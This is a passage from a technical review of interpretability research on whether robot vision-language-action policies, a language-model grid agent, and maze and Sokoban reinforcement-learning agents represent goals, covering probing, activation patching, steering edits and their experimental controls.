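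Bernardi and colleagues found that a variable can be decoded accurately from neural activity even when its CCGP is at chance. Monkeys learned, for each of four images, whether to hold or release a button and whether to expect a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules applied. Just after an image appeared, a decoder could read the current set of rules from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, decoding accuracy was also about 90%, but CCGP was about 80%, both measured in a 0.9-second window that ended before the neurons could respond to the image.

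CCGP also fell when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding showed no significant change. This is weaker evidence of a link with behaviour than it seems, because in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex the two measures fell by similar amounts, 6.9 points for CCGP and 6.3 for decoding. The drop in decoding missed significance because its estimate was about three times as uncertain.

Their results from a small artificial network support the score more clearly. They trained the network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than four. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and an ordinary decoder could read all 35 from the last hidden layer. CCGP was significantly above chance only for the two that the network had learned to report. A tester relying on ordinary decoding would have concluded that the network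 also represented 33 variables it didn't need for the task.

Training can also create a code that generalises. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes neurons whose preference for one context over another carried over between two sets of stimuli by the end of learning, but not early on.

### Policies that encode the new target and take the old one

Jiang and colleagues combined a behavioural test with probes. They used ten simulated scenes from LIBERO and six real ones, each with six objects. They kept the scene and the robot's starting state fixed and changed the object in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. In simulation they tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. With the original instructions, all four completed at least 98% of the simulated tasks.

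| Setting and policy | Approaches new target | Completes task with it | Approaches old target | Completes task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulated, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulated, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulated, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
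| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Language did affect the policies' behaviour. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On the Goal tasks, where the scene doesn't reveal what to do, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. They also applied each policy's own output stage to its intermediate activations, which gave a provisional action at each layer. Naming another visible object shifted these provisional actions. But they analysed only one run per policy, and they measured the size of the shift, not whether it was towards the new object.

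They then trained linear probes on the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at the instruction's tokens (the pieces each model splits the text into). The probes identified the new target with essentially perfect accuracy, both before and after the policies' final training on the tasks. The activations therefore contained information identifying the new target, even though the policies nearly always took the old one.

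Interpreting this finding requires a comparison with a probe on the raw input, which Jiang and colleagues do not report. The tokens they read include the word "milk", so a probe on the text would also have been perfect. The result shows that the policies kept the name of the object, but not that they had found the milk in the image, let alone adopted it as a target. In one π0.5 example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce.

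The probes could also identify the scene from the same tokens with near-perfect accuracy. This is more surprising, since each object's name occurs with six of the ten simulated scenes and so cannot identify the scene by itself. The network must have added visual information to the words. To see which of the two dominated, Jiang and colleagues broke the activations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain:

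U(scene) = R²(scene and target) − R²(target),

where R² is the share of variation that the named factors explain. They calculated U(target) in the same way. After the final training, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the target, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. That fits the behaviour, although it doesn't establish the cause.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the action expert through attention, which combines information from different tokens. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, the corresponding shares were 18% to 23%, 13.5% and about 12%. They conclude that instruction tokens contribute weakly.

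A small attention share can still have a large effect. On RoboTwin 2.0, where π0.5's share was lowest, a random sentence cut its success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%. One word can determine the choice between left and right, while images supply nearly everything else the arm needs. The behavioural results are therefore the best evidence that the new target did not control the choice, and the attention shares add little.

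A decodable goal therefore need not govern behaviour. Grant and colleagues could tell four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy from activations in π0.5's action expert, but they did not show that those activations select the goal. Decoding may still be informative if the variable requires more than retaining the instruction's words, as the target's location does. *Beyond Linear Decodability* reports that, across 515 instructions in 256 scenes, success rates tended to be higher for instructions where the probe located the target more accurately. This is compatible with the result of Jiang and colleagues, because a policy can retain the word "milk" without locating the milk. It is only a correlation, however, and large, distinctive objects could make both the decoding and the task easier.

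### A decoded map of a grid world

The same questions arise for a language model that acts through text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, including walls, the model's position and the goal square. The model reasoned briefly before each move.

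The researchers recorded activations at the last tokens of the prompt, before the reasoning began. Given these activations and the coordinates of one cell, the probe classified the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. The last tokens don't describe the grid, so any information about it that the probe found there must have come from earlier in the prompt. This makes the design stronger than reading a target from the word that names it.

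A probe with one hidden layer classified 75.7% of cells correctly on 11 by 11 grids, while a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. The decoded maps marked several cells around the goal as the goal and showed walls poorly, but the most likely goal cell was on average less than two steps from the true one.

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. The gap is weak evidence, because the linear probe could only add the coordinates' contribution to the activations' contribution. On any one grid, it could separate walls from open cells only along a straight line, even if the network encoded each cell linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test. The nonlinear probe has the opposite weakness, since it can compute things that the model does not. In the cup example, it could work out the destination from the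 direction of movement and the layout, even if the policy encoded only the direction and the layout.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. This ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. The researchers conclude that many failures came from the model representing the grid inaccurately, and that it was still pursuing the goal.

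Some of the 57.9% could be coincidence. The model has only four possible moves, and a move that is wrong for the true goal will often be right for a goal one or two cells away. Randomly shifting the errors in the decoded maps would show how often this happens. The true grid also predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did, since about 87% of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, so at least some of the map's errors come from the probe rather than the model.

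The timing of the recording also matters. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Recording only at the end would have revealed more about the movement and less about the goal.

Arghal and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether the model uses the decoded map. They prepared pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and called for different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers changed it, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the answer. Copying at the grid tokens amounts to giving the model the other grid, and copying at the last token amounts to giving it the other answer, so neither isolates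 the effect of the decoded map. The copies that left the move unchanged are equally hard to interpret, because the model can reread the original grid in its prompt while it reasons.

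## Copying activations from one robot task into another

A probe may decode a goal that has no effect on behaviour, so an experimenter also has to change the activations and watch the arm. Grant and colleagues did this with six policies in more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all of them simulated. They concluded that fine-tuned VLAs learn motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. Their main experiment supports a narrower conclusion because of where in the network they changed the activations.

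### The procedure

The experiment needs two tasks, A and B, that the policy does well. The experimenter runs A normally and saves the activations at chosen layers each time the policy computes new movements. The policy then starts task B, with B's camera images and instruction as input. Each time the policy computes movements, the experimenter replaces the activations at those layers with the ones saved at the same step of A. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues replaced the activations at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

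They reasoned that the arm should search the current scene for task A's object if the copied activations encode a goal, and repeat task A's movements, whether or not anything is there, if they encode a path. With π0.5, the arm nearly always repeated task A's movements. Objects still moved in some runs, but they were task B's objects.

### Counting overrides

To score a patched run, the researchers compared the directions of its actions with those in ordinary runs of A and B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed:

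Δ = cos(patched run, A) − cos(patched run, B).

A run follows A if Δ is above 0.05 and follows B if Δ is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie. The override rate leaves out the ties:

override rate = runs that follow A / (runs that follow A + runs that follow B).

A tie can mean that A and B need similar movements, or that the patched run resembles neither. The table also gives a second rate, which includes every run and counts any Δ above zero as an override. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, this second rate uses the hand's velocity instead of the policy's actions.

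| Policy | Runs | Override rate, ties excluded | All runs counted | Task B still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA are the same under both ways of counting, but the other three figures fall. X-VLA has the highest headline rate, 99.8%, but its rate was 39.5% when the researchers scored its actions and counted every run. The headline rate therefore seems to apply to only about two fifths of its runs. In a smaller experiment, all 54 X-VLA runs followed A, so the choice of task pairs probably matters a great deal.

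Only 5.6% of GR00T's runs were ties, so its rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% mainly because the measure changes. Its actions often resembled task A's, but its hand seldom moved as it had in A. SmolVLA had no ties, but its 52.1% is the average of two different interventions. Overwriting its action expert gave an override rate of 78.6% and usually sent the arm to the wrong place. Overwriting its vision-language part gave a rate of 25.6%, and the arm tended to stall. On MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, SmolVLA's rate was only 12.4%.

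The sixth policy, ACT, takes no instructions. Copying activations left its actions bit-for-bit identical, so the patch evidently never reached the part of the network that produces them. Grant and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from this result.

Comparing directions step by step could miss a path that starts like A's and then diverges. The researchers also compared the hand's whole path in 338 of the π0.5 runs, using a method that tolerates differences in speed. The path was closer to A's in 87.0% of them. On the long tasks the figure was 45.8%, partly because patching often cut the run short, but this comparison covered only 24 runs.

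### Content or disruption

Overwriting two layers might simply break the policy and make the arm drift into the nearest practised movement. The activations that Grant and colleagues copied into π0.5 were unusual for the new scene. In one of the layers, they were more than twice as far from the activations seen in ordinary runs as other ordinary activations were, by a standard measure of distance.

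As a control, the researchers replaced the copied activations with random ones of the same overall size in the same two layers. In 50 runs, 22% followed A, 42% followed B and 36% were ties. With real activations from A, 99.6% of runs on the same group of tasks followed A. The random activations were at least as far from normal as the real ones, so abnormality alone doesn't explain the override.

The control also gives a baseline for the column that counts every run. When the researchers repeated it on π0.5 with 200 runs and assigned each one to A or B, 45.5% went to A. X-VLA's 52.8% and SmolVLA's 52.1% are not far above that. These two policies may respond to random activations differently than π0.5 does, but their overall rates are poor evidence that the patch did more than disrupt them.

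The override rate is a coarse measure. When the researchers shuffled the saved steps of A before copying them in, between about 70% and 87% of runs still counted as following A, although an arm that receives a task's steps in random order cannot be carrying out the task. The rate therefore shows only that a run leans towards A's movements, not that it completes A or seeks A's object.

They also varied the strength of the patch by mixing A's activations with the live ones:

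h = (1 − α) h_live + α h_A.

At α = 0.25, 4 of 35 runs followed A, and B's success rate dropped from 97% to 54%. At α = 0.5, 34 of 35 followed A. Weak patches therefore disrupted the original task before they redirected the arm. This fits a growing bias in the movements better than a switch that selects one task.

### The same patch on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the policy on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it then succeeded in 76.2% of 210 ordinary trials. They then copied activations between two of the tasks: stacking a gray block on a blue one and putting a soft toy in a bowl.

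With the activations from block stacking, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction asked for the toy. With the activations from the toy task and an instruction to stack the blocks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without a patch, the arm did the task it had not been asked to do in none of 49 trials, and with random activations it did so in one of 48.

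The researchers then moved A's object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the patched arm went to the old position. If nothing was there, it closed on air. If the researchers had swapped two blocks, it picked up the wrong one and stacked it smoothly. When they removed the patch and gave the policy A's instruction, the arm reached for the object in its new position.

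### Why the patched arm could not have followed the object

The last two results look as if they conflict, but they follow from the way π0.5 computes a movement. Each correction that its action expert adds to the starting noise ε depends on the activations in the last layer. In the recorded run,

a_A = ε_A + corrections_A,

where a_A is the resulting short run of movements. If the experimenter overwrites the last layer at every step, the new run adds the same corrections to its own noise:

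a = ε_B + corrections_A = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A).

This formula does not depend on the new scene. If the experimenter also reuses the old noise, the last term disappears and a equals a_A. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that the match is exact. They also reused the noise on the physical arm, so the patch amounted to replaying the arm's recorded commands.

Any policy with this design would go to the old position under such a patch, even one that perfectly represented the object, the outcome and the user's wishes, because the camera image had no way to change the movement after the overwritten layer. The 50 out of 50 result is a sound measurement of what the last layers carry, but it cannot show that the policy has no goal. Every policy has to turn its goal into particular movements somewhere, and the end of an action expert is the obvious place. The unpatched trials are better evidence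 of what this policy was doing, and in those it followed the object.

Three other findings look different in this light:

- **Less training data made no difference.** The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and all 54 patched runs followed A each time. They took this as evidence that a shortage of data doesn't cause the tie to coordinates. But a playback would work equally well however the policy had learned its movements.
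- **The simulated runs contain a large error.** The researchers didn't reuse the noise in simulation. In two checks, the resulting error was 2.18 and 3.73, while the action itself had a size of 1.03. That may be why patched runs kept A's general direction without handling A's objects.
- **The coordinates may not be absolute.** In simulation, π0.5 outputs changes in the hand's position, so a playback reaches the same point only if the hand starts from the same place. Starting the arm elsewhere would test this. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate fixed coordinates from coordinates relative to the scene.

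The argument that the simulated policies store locations therefore rests on their behaviour, such as their failures in LIBERO-PRO when objects moved. The override experiment is consistent with those failures but adds little further evidence. The researchers overwrote activations in OpenVLA-OFT at several depths, from the first layer to the last. The objection also applies to that model wherever the later layers receive only the overwritten activations.

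### Choosing a task without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also edited the vision-language part. This experiment is more informative about goals because the action expert can still respond to the scene. They replaced the instruction with an equally long string of function words, so the policy had no request. They then changed the activations at those words' positions, using activations saved while the policy had the true instruction, and counted how often it did the chosen task.

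For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the most successful edit replaced the activations with their average under the true instruction. For the other models, it added the difference between the activations under the true instruction and under the filler at each position.

| Input | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
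| Filler, with the chosen task's edit | 91% | 88% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler, with a random edit | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Filler, with another task's edit | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edit restored the choice of task in four of the five policies, though only partly in X-VLA. The two control edits did not restore it. In π0.5, adding a single direction to the activations at every instruction position in one early layer produced the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size.

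These activations select what the arm does, which decoding could not show. But the objects were in their usual places, so the edit would have succeeded whether it selected a goal or a stored path to a fixed location. The researchers also took the activations from runs in the same scene, and they didn't test the edit against a real instruction to do something else.

Another of their results suggests that the instruction may work partly as a label for a practised task. When they changed only the object's name in the instruction, they found no reliable change in where π0.5's hand ended up, in 220 runs on the Object tasks and 180 on the Goal tasks. If π0.5 used the name to find the object, its hand should have ended up somewhere else.

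Moving the objects would help settle this. The UR10e policy suits this test because it already follows a moved object when given an ordinary instruction. The experimenter would give it the filler, add the edit for stacking blocks, and put the blocks somewhere they had never been in the demonstrations. If the arm reached the blocks, the edit would have supplied something that the rest of the network could combine with the current image. If the arm went to the old position, the edit would have selected a place.

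The researchers also tried a much smaller patch in π0.5's action expert, copying only the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished the tasks. A probe could identify the task from these dimensions, but the arm still completed its own task every time on three of five task pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that the goal and the details of movement occupy separate parts of the layer. However, copying 15 dimensions associated with the direction of movement made just as little difference, so both patches may have been too small to have an effect.

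### What other interventions add

An experimenter can also average π0's activations at the instruction tokens over a task's demonstrations, which gives a kind of summary of the task. Blending from one task's summary to another's during an episode lets π0 combine halves of tasks it learned separately, such as picking up the cream cheese (from one task) and putting something on the cabinet (from another). Its success rate on such combinations rises from about 10% to more than 80%, as long as the objects stay where they were in training.

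Suppose the wine bottle is moved elsewhere within reach and orange juice is put in its old place. Given the words and the summary for the wine bottle, π0 goes to the old place and picks up the juice, even though it could have used the live image to find the bottle. This is much better evidence than a playback from the last layers that π0 ties an object's name to a place. The result applies to a version of π0 trained on a few fixed layouts, and the UR10e result shows that a related policy can behave differently.

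Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for directions in the activations that correspond to words, and found some for the speed and direction of movement. Amplifying these changed how π0 and OpenVLA moved, in simulation and on a UR5 arm, without retraining. This shows that researchers can control a policy through meaningful internal variables. But an arm can move faster or higher towards the same goal, so the result doesn't show whether the policy has a goal.

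Steering the choice of object would be more relevant. Swann and colleagues and Buurmeijer and colleagues have recently controlled individual features of a VLA's activations, which allows narrower edits than overwriting a layer. Grant and colleagues cite Swann's results as feature-level evidence that more varied training data makes a policy harder to override. The experimenter would still have to move the objects to learn whether a feature represents an object or a location.

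Patching shows whether some activations are enough to produce a behaviour, while blocking connections shows whether the behaviour needs those activations. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between parts of π0.5 and measured success in 200 runs on each group of LIBERO tasks.

| What they blocked in π0.5 | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
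| Exchange between image and instruction tokens | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| The expert's access to instruction tokens | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| The expert's access to image tokens | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Goal column suggests that π0.5's route from image to action also carries the instruction. Shi and colleagues instead conclude that the policy relies mainly on this route and that this limits the role of language. The Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction. It did just as well when the expert couldn't read the instruction tokens, so the instruction must have reached the expert another way, most likely through image tokens that had picked up its content earlier. When the researchers blocked that earlier exchange, success fell to 11.5%, even though the expert could still read the instruction directly.

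This would also explain why Grant and colleagues' editing experiment had no effect when they first tried layers 9 and 13 of π0.5's vision-language part, but succeeded at layers 2 and 5. By the middle layers, the request may already have spread to the image tokens, so an edit at the instruction's positions would come too late.

Information reaches OpenVLA's actions by a different route. The model has no separate expert, so Shi and colleagues blocked access from the tokens that produce its actions. When those tokens couldn't access the text tokens, OpenVLA failed every task. When they couldn't access the image tokens, it still completed 44% of the Spatial tasks and 16% of the Goal tasks. The text tokens come after the image tokens and can absorb information from them, so they may carry much of the scene as well as the request. A layer or token position that works for copying activations in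 one policy may therefore be useless in another.

Blocking can also mislead. On the long tasks, blocking the exchange between image and instruction reduced π0.5's success rate to zero, but also stopping the expert from reading the instruction tokens raised it to 71.5%. The long tasks therefore don't strictly need the exchange. With only the exchange blocked, the expert may have failed because it was reading instruction tokens in a form that never appeared in its training.

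### Choosing the layer, time and controls for a patch

Suppose the tester records a run in which the cup policy makes the arm take the cup to the tray, then copies activations from it into a second run, where the instruction is to use the sink and the tray is in a new place. The conclusions the tester can draw from the result depend on where the copied activations come from.

| Activations copied from the tray run | If the policy represents the goal | If it stores a path | Does the patch separate them? |
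|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tokens, early layers | Cup goes to the tray's new place | Cup goes to the old place | Yes |
| Image tokens, after they absorb the instruction | Cup may go to the old place | Cup goes to the old place | Poorly |
| Last layers of the action expert | Cup goes to the old place | Cup goes to the old place | No |

The middle row is easy to overlook. Image tokens from the old run encode the old scene, so copying them can transfer the tray's former position along with the request. Even a policy that represents the outcome could then move to the wrong place. One solution is to record two runs that differ only in the instruction and copy the difference between their activations, which cancels out most of the scene information. Another is to average the activations over many tray positions, so that the result doesn't encode any single position.

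The best layer to patch differs between policies, so the tester should try several and choose one using a separate set of scenes. Later layers should still be able to read the live image. To check this, the tester can move an object slightly while the patch is active and see whether the policy's actions change at all. If they don't, the patch is just replaying actions from the other task, and the tester should move it to an earlier layer.

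**Timing** matters because most VLAs process the instruction again each time they compute movements. A patch to the request has to stay in place at every computation, or the policy will go back to the sink. The patch should also begin before the arm is committed to a movement. In GR00T N1.5, disabling features only in the early part of a run lowered performance by 29.7 points, nearly as much as the 30.5 points from disabling them throughout. Disabling them in the middle or at the end lowered it by about 14. π0.5 also computes 50 movements at a time, so a patch cannot change a batch that the arm is already carrying out.

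A useful set of controls would be:

- The same run with its own activations copied back in, which should change nothing. If a patch from another task also changes nothing, the tester should check that it reaches the output at all, as it failed to do in ACT.
- A random patch of the same size at the same layer and time, to measure the effect of disruption.
- A patch from a third task, such as taking the cup to a shelf. This should send the cup to the shelf, not the tray.
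- The same starting noise in the patched and unpatched runs, for policies that build their movements from noise. Repeating the comparison with several noise samples shows whether the result depends on one of them.

As in the behavioural tests, the tester should note where the arm goes in each run. A similarity score such as the override rate can't replace this, because movements towards the tray's old place and towards its new place may both resemble the recorded run more than they resemble a trip to the sink.

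## Editing the goal inside maze and puzzle agents

When experimenters overwrote the last layers of a robot policy, the arm replayed old movements, which it would have done whether or not the policy represented a goal. Small networks that solve mazes and puzzles have given clearer results, because researchers could change where an agent was heading while the network still computed the route. These agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and the training program makes those that earn reward more likely, rather than by imitating a demonstrator. The results therefore show what positive evidence for a goal representation looks like, but not how often imitation produces one.

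### A mouse with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. At each step the network receives a small picture of the maze and either moves the mouse up, down, left or right or leaves it in place. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training used 100,000 randomly generated mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so a mouse that sought the cheese and a mouse that sought the corner would have done about equally well in training.

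To separate the two, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere and selected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often headed for the corner in the others, an example of goal misgeneralization. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the number of steps from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The mouse was less likely to go to cheese that was further away. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the maze's layout influences which one it pursues.

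### Moving the cheese inside the network

The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small calculation at every position in the picture. Each layer's activations form a stack of grids, called channels, laid out like the maze. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. The researchers looked at plots of these channels and found 11 whose strongest activations tracked the cheese's position.

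They then patched these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. If the channels encode only where the cheese is, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. In 200 mazes, patches from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases, while patches from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed it in 40%. The 40% includes any change of move, whether or not the new move led towards the cheese's location in the other maze.

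A second measurement was less favourable. The researchers averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and also patched 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered only for the first group, as the hypothesis predicts. But patches that kept the cheese in place still had 70% of the effect of patches that didn't, so the channels must influence the mouse in other ways too. Averaging over all squares can hide large changes at a few junctions, which may be why this result looks weaker than the one at the forks.

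The most striking experiment needed no second maze. The researchers set a single activation in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, a large positive value, at the grid position corresponding to some square, and kept it there while the mouse moved. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, marked each square in turn and calculated

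score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t moves on the shortest path to the marked square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 for the single activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are typical probabilities per move, so they shouldn't be read as success rates. At 0.695 per move, the chance of walking a ten-step path without one wrong move is under 3%, although a mouse that hesitates or turns back may still arrive.

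The edit gave only partial control and worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

### Why a new route is better evidence than a replayed one

The robot patch carried complete movements, but the maze edit was a single number at one position, with no information about walls. To reach the marked square, the mouse might have to go up and then right in one maze, but start by going left in another. An activation that encoded a movement would have pushed the mouse the same way at every step. The network is also unlikely to have followed a stored path, because the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, so the network had not practised routes to most of these squares. The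 later layers must have combined the marked location with the walls in the current picture.

The standard for a goal representation requires this kind of redirection, with movements fitted to the present scene. An equivalent edit to the cup policy would mark a new position for the tray without changing the camera image. The tester would then check whether the arm went there and avoided any obstacles.

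The mouse could reach some squares by heading roughly towards the mark and following the corridors, without taking account of the whole route. The best test of this simpler explanation would use squares whose route starts by leading away from them, but the averages don't separate these from the rest. At a given straight-line distance, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese at the end of a longer path, which is some evidence that the network does more than head in a straight line.

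### A marked location is not a choice of goal

Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek the cheese more. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

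These results suggest that the edits change where the network represents the cheese, rather than how strongly the mouse is drawn to it. The mouse also ignored some marked locations, just as it ignores some real cheese. The 11 channels therefore supply the location of a possible target, and something else in the network determines whether the mouse goes there or to the corner. The researchers could also influence that choice. They subtracted the activations for a maze from those for the same maze with its top-right passage extended upwards, then added the difference while the mouse was moving. This made the corner attract the mouse more strongly, but subtracting the same difference did not weaken the attraction.

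A tester should expect the same division in a robot policy. Editing the activations that encode the tray's position may redirect the arm without showing why the arm goes to the tray instead of the sink.

The maze network also can't show which features of the cheese matter, because cheese was the only object it ever met. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects with a particular shape and colour, then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. They gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

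P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

For 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often, so the preferences were largely consistent. Shape usually affected preferences more than colour did. An agent trained to seek one object and then another kept some preference for the features of the first. The researchers tested only behaviour, but agents like these would suit an editing experiment, because a researcher could find out whether a channel tracks a shape, a colour or the whole object.

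### Plans for steps and plans for boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans inside an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a separate model for predicting the results of its moves. The agent has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

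They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. The first prediction concerns the agent's movements and the second concerns their effects on the boxes. These are less completely separated than with the reverse pliers, because the agent always moves in the same direction as the box it pushes. A probe for pushes could therefore succeed partly by detecting steps.

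Both kinds of probe did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw board. A probe that used only the 32 activations at a square did nearly as well as one that also used the neighbouring squares, so the network evidently stores its plan for each square at the matching position in its grid. When drawn as arrows, the decoded answers often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

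The agent's plans also improved when it had more time to compute. The researchers held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately over those passes. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the probes became accurate. This timing is weaker evidence that the two are linked, since many abilities improve together early in training. The agent also formed workable plans in some unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through, but these were individual examples, not a measured success rate.

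### Changing the route but not the goal

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues wrote new answers into them. For a square at position (x, y), they replaced the activations g with

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k,

where w_k is the list of weights by which the probe recognises answer k, such as "push right" or "never".

The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. Rotating and reflecting the designs gave 200 levels of each type. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added a "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors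 of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better at every layer, so the plans influence the agent's behaviour. The random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates had a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across five sets. Some random disturbances were evidently enough to push the agent off the short route, which left only the long one. This makes the first layer's 56.2% for boxes the least convincing of the six results.

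The edit marked only one square of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. In this respect the experiment resembles the redirection of the mouse. But the boxes ended up on targets either way, so Bush and colleagues changed only how the agent reached its goal. Their edits show that the network has a flexible plan that it acts on, but they don't show where or how it represents the outcome that the plan serves.

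### A plan that grows from the target

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to the goal by working out how a second Sokoban agent of the same design builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store future movements. In one channel, for example, high activation at a square means that a box arriving there will move right. Preventing these 59 channels from carrying over information from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

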